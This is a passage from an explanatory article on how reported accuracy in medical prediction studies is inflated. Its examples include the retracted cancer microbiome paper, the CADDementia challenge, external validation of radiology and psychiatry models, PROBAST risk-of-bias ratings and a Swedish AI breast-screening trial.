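The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They said the normalisation method was not given the cancer types. They also trained classifiers separately on data from each sequencing centre, with and without normalisation, and got equivalent AUCs. This is good evidence that normalisation was not the only source of the accuracy, but it doesn't address the miscounted human sequences, which are also in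 the raw counts.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues checked their databases for that problem and found human contamination in about 1% of the genomes. They attributed the extra human sequences that Gihawi and colleagues had detected to a reference genome that did not exist in 2020. They then repeated the work with stricter cleaning, and with their critics' method, and still found differences between cancers.

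One of their analyses used the original counts for 184 kinds of bacteria that another laboratory had also found in tumours. Balanced accuracy was 73–79% for 24 to 32 types of cancer. If this is the usual average of sensitivity and specificity for each cancer against all the others, chance would give 50%. The gap between these figures and the original 95–100% doesn't measure how far accuracy fell, because the tasks and measures differ.

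*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper four months after this reply. All its authors agreed to the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), and by then other papers had cited it 610 times. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Rob Knight, who led the work, called the retraction warranted but said the major conclusions are true.

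*Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* recounted the microbes in 5,734 of the samples and found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. At least a dozen other studies had reused those counts. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had used the data to predict survival and drug response, but withdrew their paper in *Retraction Note* because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method.

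*Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, from April 2026, concludes that many reported links between microbes and cancer are probably false but that others are trustworthy. The researchers showed in the laboratory that the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus* makes oral cancer cells grow and spread faster. This supports a role for one microbe in one cancer, which is a much weaker claim than that most cancers can be diagnosed almost perfectly from microbes.

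### The CADDementia challenge

A challenge with hidden diagnoses can measure how inflated an algorithm's accuracy is before the result is published. The CADDementia challenge released brain scans of 384 people from three medical centres, 30 with diagnoses and 354 without. Fifteen teams submitted 29 algorithms that sorted people into three groups: Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and healthy. Most teams trained on other public data, mainly from ADNI, and used the 30 scans with diagnoses to tune or check their algorithms.

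The 29 algorithms averaged 72% accuracy on the 30 scans, according to their teams, and 52% on the 354 hidden scans. Every algorithm did worse on the hidden scans, by between 1 and 48 percentage points. The best scored 63% on them, while calling everyone healthy would have scored 36%.

The groups of 30 and 354 people came from the same centres, so differences between populations explain little of this fall. Luck may explain some of it, because all the algorithms were tested on the same 30 people, and an unusually easy group would have raised every score. But an accuracy of 72% on 30 people has a standard error of 8 points, so luck alone is very unlikely to account for 20 points.

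Some teams entered two versions of an algorithm that differed only in whether the team had used the 30 scans to set any part of it. The comparison between them is cleaner because both were tested on the same people.

| What the team set | Data used to set it | Accuracy on the 30 scans | Accuracy on the 354 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic thresholds | ADNI | 50% | 49.2% |
| | The 30 scans | 73% | 48.3% |
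| Assumed share of each diagnosis | None (equal shares) | 73% | 63.0% |
| | The 30 scans | 80% | 59.9% |
| Choice of features | ADNI | 77% | 54.0% |
| | ADNI and the 30 scans | 80% | 53.7% |

Using the 30 scans raised the score on those scans by 3 to 23 points but did not improve accuracy on the hidden scans in any of the three pairs. The largest gain came from adjusting the thresholds to 30 people, which added 23 points to the reported accuracy and slightly lowered accuracy on everyone else.

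The low accuracy on the hidden scans has causes besides optimism. The Alzheimer's patients in the challenge had an average age of 66, about ten years younger than those in ADNI, on which many of the algorithms had been trained. Three groups are also harder to separate than two. The winning algorithm had an AUC of 0.87 for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from the other two groups but only 0.63 for mild cognitive impairment. Part of the older literature's success with Alzheimer's disease therefore holds up on hidden data.

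### Other hospitals, countries and trials

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that had been tested on data from elsewhere. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that more than 80% of them did worse on the external data and that 24% did substantially worse, which the reviewers defined as a loss of at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

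If the two scores differed only by chance, about half the algorithms would have done worse on the external test. So most of these falls are probably real, but we can't tell from the count how much of each fall comes from optimism in the original score. The review also includes only algorithms with a published external test, and teams may be less willing to publish a failure.

An external dataset can also be too easy. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes a public collection of breast ultrasound images that was used as an external test and contained very straightforward examples. A good score on such images is weak evidence of how the algorithm would do in an ordinary clinic.

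In psychiatry, researchers seldom run an external test. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry*, reviewed 476 studies with 118,137 participants. They found no independent test for 84% of the models and improper cross-validation for 52%. Studies that validated their models on people from another country reported lower performance. The comparison is between different studies, and teams that seek data from another country may also be more careful in other ways, so the difference can't all be attributed to nationality or health care.

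Clinical trials offer a stricter test, because they follow written protocols and record outcomes in similar ways. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud et al., 2024) used data from several trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Its models predicted well which patients would improve in the trial used to develop them, but did no better than chance in the other trials. Pooling several trials to predict the results of another did not help. A model can do well within its own trial because it overfits or because it learns relationships that hold only there. Testing it in a different trial does not show which happened, but in either case the model would not help a doctor choose a drug for a new patient.

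Matching people with and without a disease on other characteristics can show what a classifier depends on, without testing it on another population. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (Coppock et al., 2024) tested whether software can recognise COVID-19 from recordings of coughs and speech. The AUC was 0.85 in the full sample, but fell to 0.62 when the infected and uninfected people had similar symptoms and other characteristics.

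Most of the classifier's success had come from differences that accompany infection but also occur in other illnesses, such as a cough. The AUC of 0.85 may still hold for people recruited in the same way. But a symptom questionnaire predicted infection better than the recordings did, so the high AUC was misleading about what the software added.

### What risk-of-bias ratings can predict

External data are often unavailable, so reviewers judge from a paper's methods whether its results are likely to be inflated. They usually use PROBAST, a set of 20 questions about a prediction study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. They normally rate a study at high risk of bias if it has a serious problem in any one of these areas.

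Diagnostic Imaging's *Meta-Analysis Finds High Risk of Bias in 83 Percent of AI Neuroimaging* describes a review of 555 psychiatric imaging models by a group that includes some of the same researchers as Chen and colleagues. The reviewers rated 461 models (83%) at high risk of bias. They found that 398 models used samples that were too small and 550 did not deal adequately with complexities in the data. They acknowledge that they may have overestimated the risk because no suitable benchmark exists for this kind of model.

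A high rating means only that the methods could have biased the result. In the depression studies, for example, a reviewer could identify leakage from the methods sections, but could not tell how large the bias was until van de Mortel and van Wingen recalculated the average. Since 99% of models are rated high, the rating also can't help a reader decide which of those models to trust.

Ratings do seem to carry some information about inflation. Chen and colleagues scored their 476 studies on their own five-star scale, which covers how representative the sample is, cross-validation, external testing, transparency, and the availability of data and models. Scores improved over the years, and studies with better scores reported lower performance. We would expect better-scoring studies to report lower performance if poor methods inflate results, but this pattern doesn't show how the same models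 later did on new patients.

Venema and colleagues (2021) tested PROBAST's risk-of-bias ratings on models that predict cardiovascular disease and its outcomes. At external validation, models rated at high risk of bias lost more of their ability to rank patients than models rated at low risk did. Most were ordinary regression models, and nearly all were rated at high risk, so the result supports using PROBAST as a rough guide across many models, but not to calculate how far any one model's performance will fall.

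PROBAST dates from 2019, and its questions suit regression best. Its 2025 update, PROBAST+AI, covers both regression and machine learning, and assesses a model's development separately from its evaluation. This separation is useful because a team can build a model badly and still measure its accuracy properly on new patients. The CADDementia organisers measured the accuracy of 29 algorithms in this way.

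### A result that held up in practice

Breast screening has produced some of the best evidence that an AI system can work outside the study that developed it. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard practice of two radiologists without AI, and they did not raise more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

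Several causes of inflation could not have affected this trial. The developers had finished the system before it began, the women were new patients in an ordinary screening programme, and random assignment made the two groups comparable. However, the trial measured how well radiologists did with the system's help, not the accuracy of the software alone. It also doesn't show that the same benefit would appear in a country with different equipment or screening intervals.

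### The fields compared

The falls in the table range from a few points to nearly all of the accuracy above chance. Some measure optimism alone and others also include a change of population, so they can't be used to rank fields. Critics also tend to choose results that look suspicious, so the reanalyses probably overstate the inflation in a typical study. Three rows use results from earlier sections: Ambroise and McLachlan on gene selection, Vieira and colleagues on psychosis classifiers, and the ADReSS speech baseline.

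| Field | Reported figure | Corrected or external figure | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth, womb recordings (Vandewiele and colleagues) | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.55 | Optimism from one error on the same data |
| Colon cancer, three genes | 93.5% | 85% | Optimism from choosing genes on all the data |
| Depression treatment, brain scans (van de Mortel and van Wingen) | About 78% | About 73% | Effect of leaving out studies with apparent leakage |
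| Depression treatment, clinical information (van de Mortel and van Wingen) | About 69% | About 66% | The same |
| Cancer type, microbial DNA (Gihawi and colleagues) | 95–100% | No agreed figure | Errors in the data, still in dispute |
| Dementia, CADDementia | 72% | 52% | Mostly optimism, with some luck in a group of 30 |
| Dementia, ADReSS speech baseline | 75% on the test set | None | Nothing yet; the figure awaits new patients |
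| COVID-19, sound recordings (Coppock and colleagues) | AUC 0.85 | AUC 0.62 | Reliance on symptoms and other differences between the groups |
| Psychosis, brain scans | About 70% | 52–54% | Mostly differences between sites, with up to about five points of selection |
| Schizophrenia treatment, trial data (Chekroud and colleagues) | High within one trial | Chance | Optimism and differences between trials |
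| Radiology, 86 algorithms (Yu and colleagues) | Varies | Lower for more than 80% | Optimism and differences between populations |
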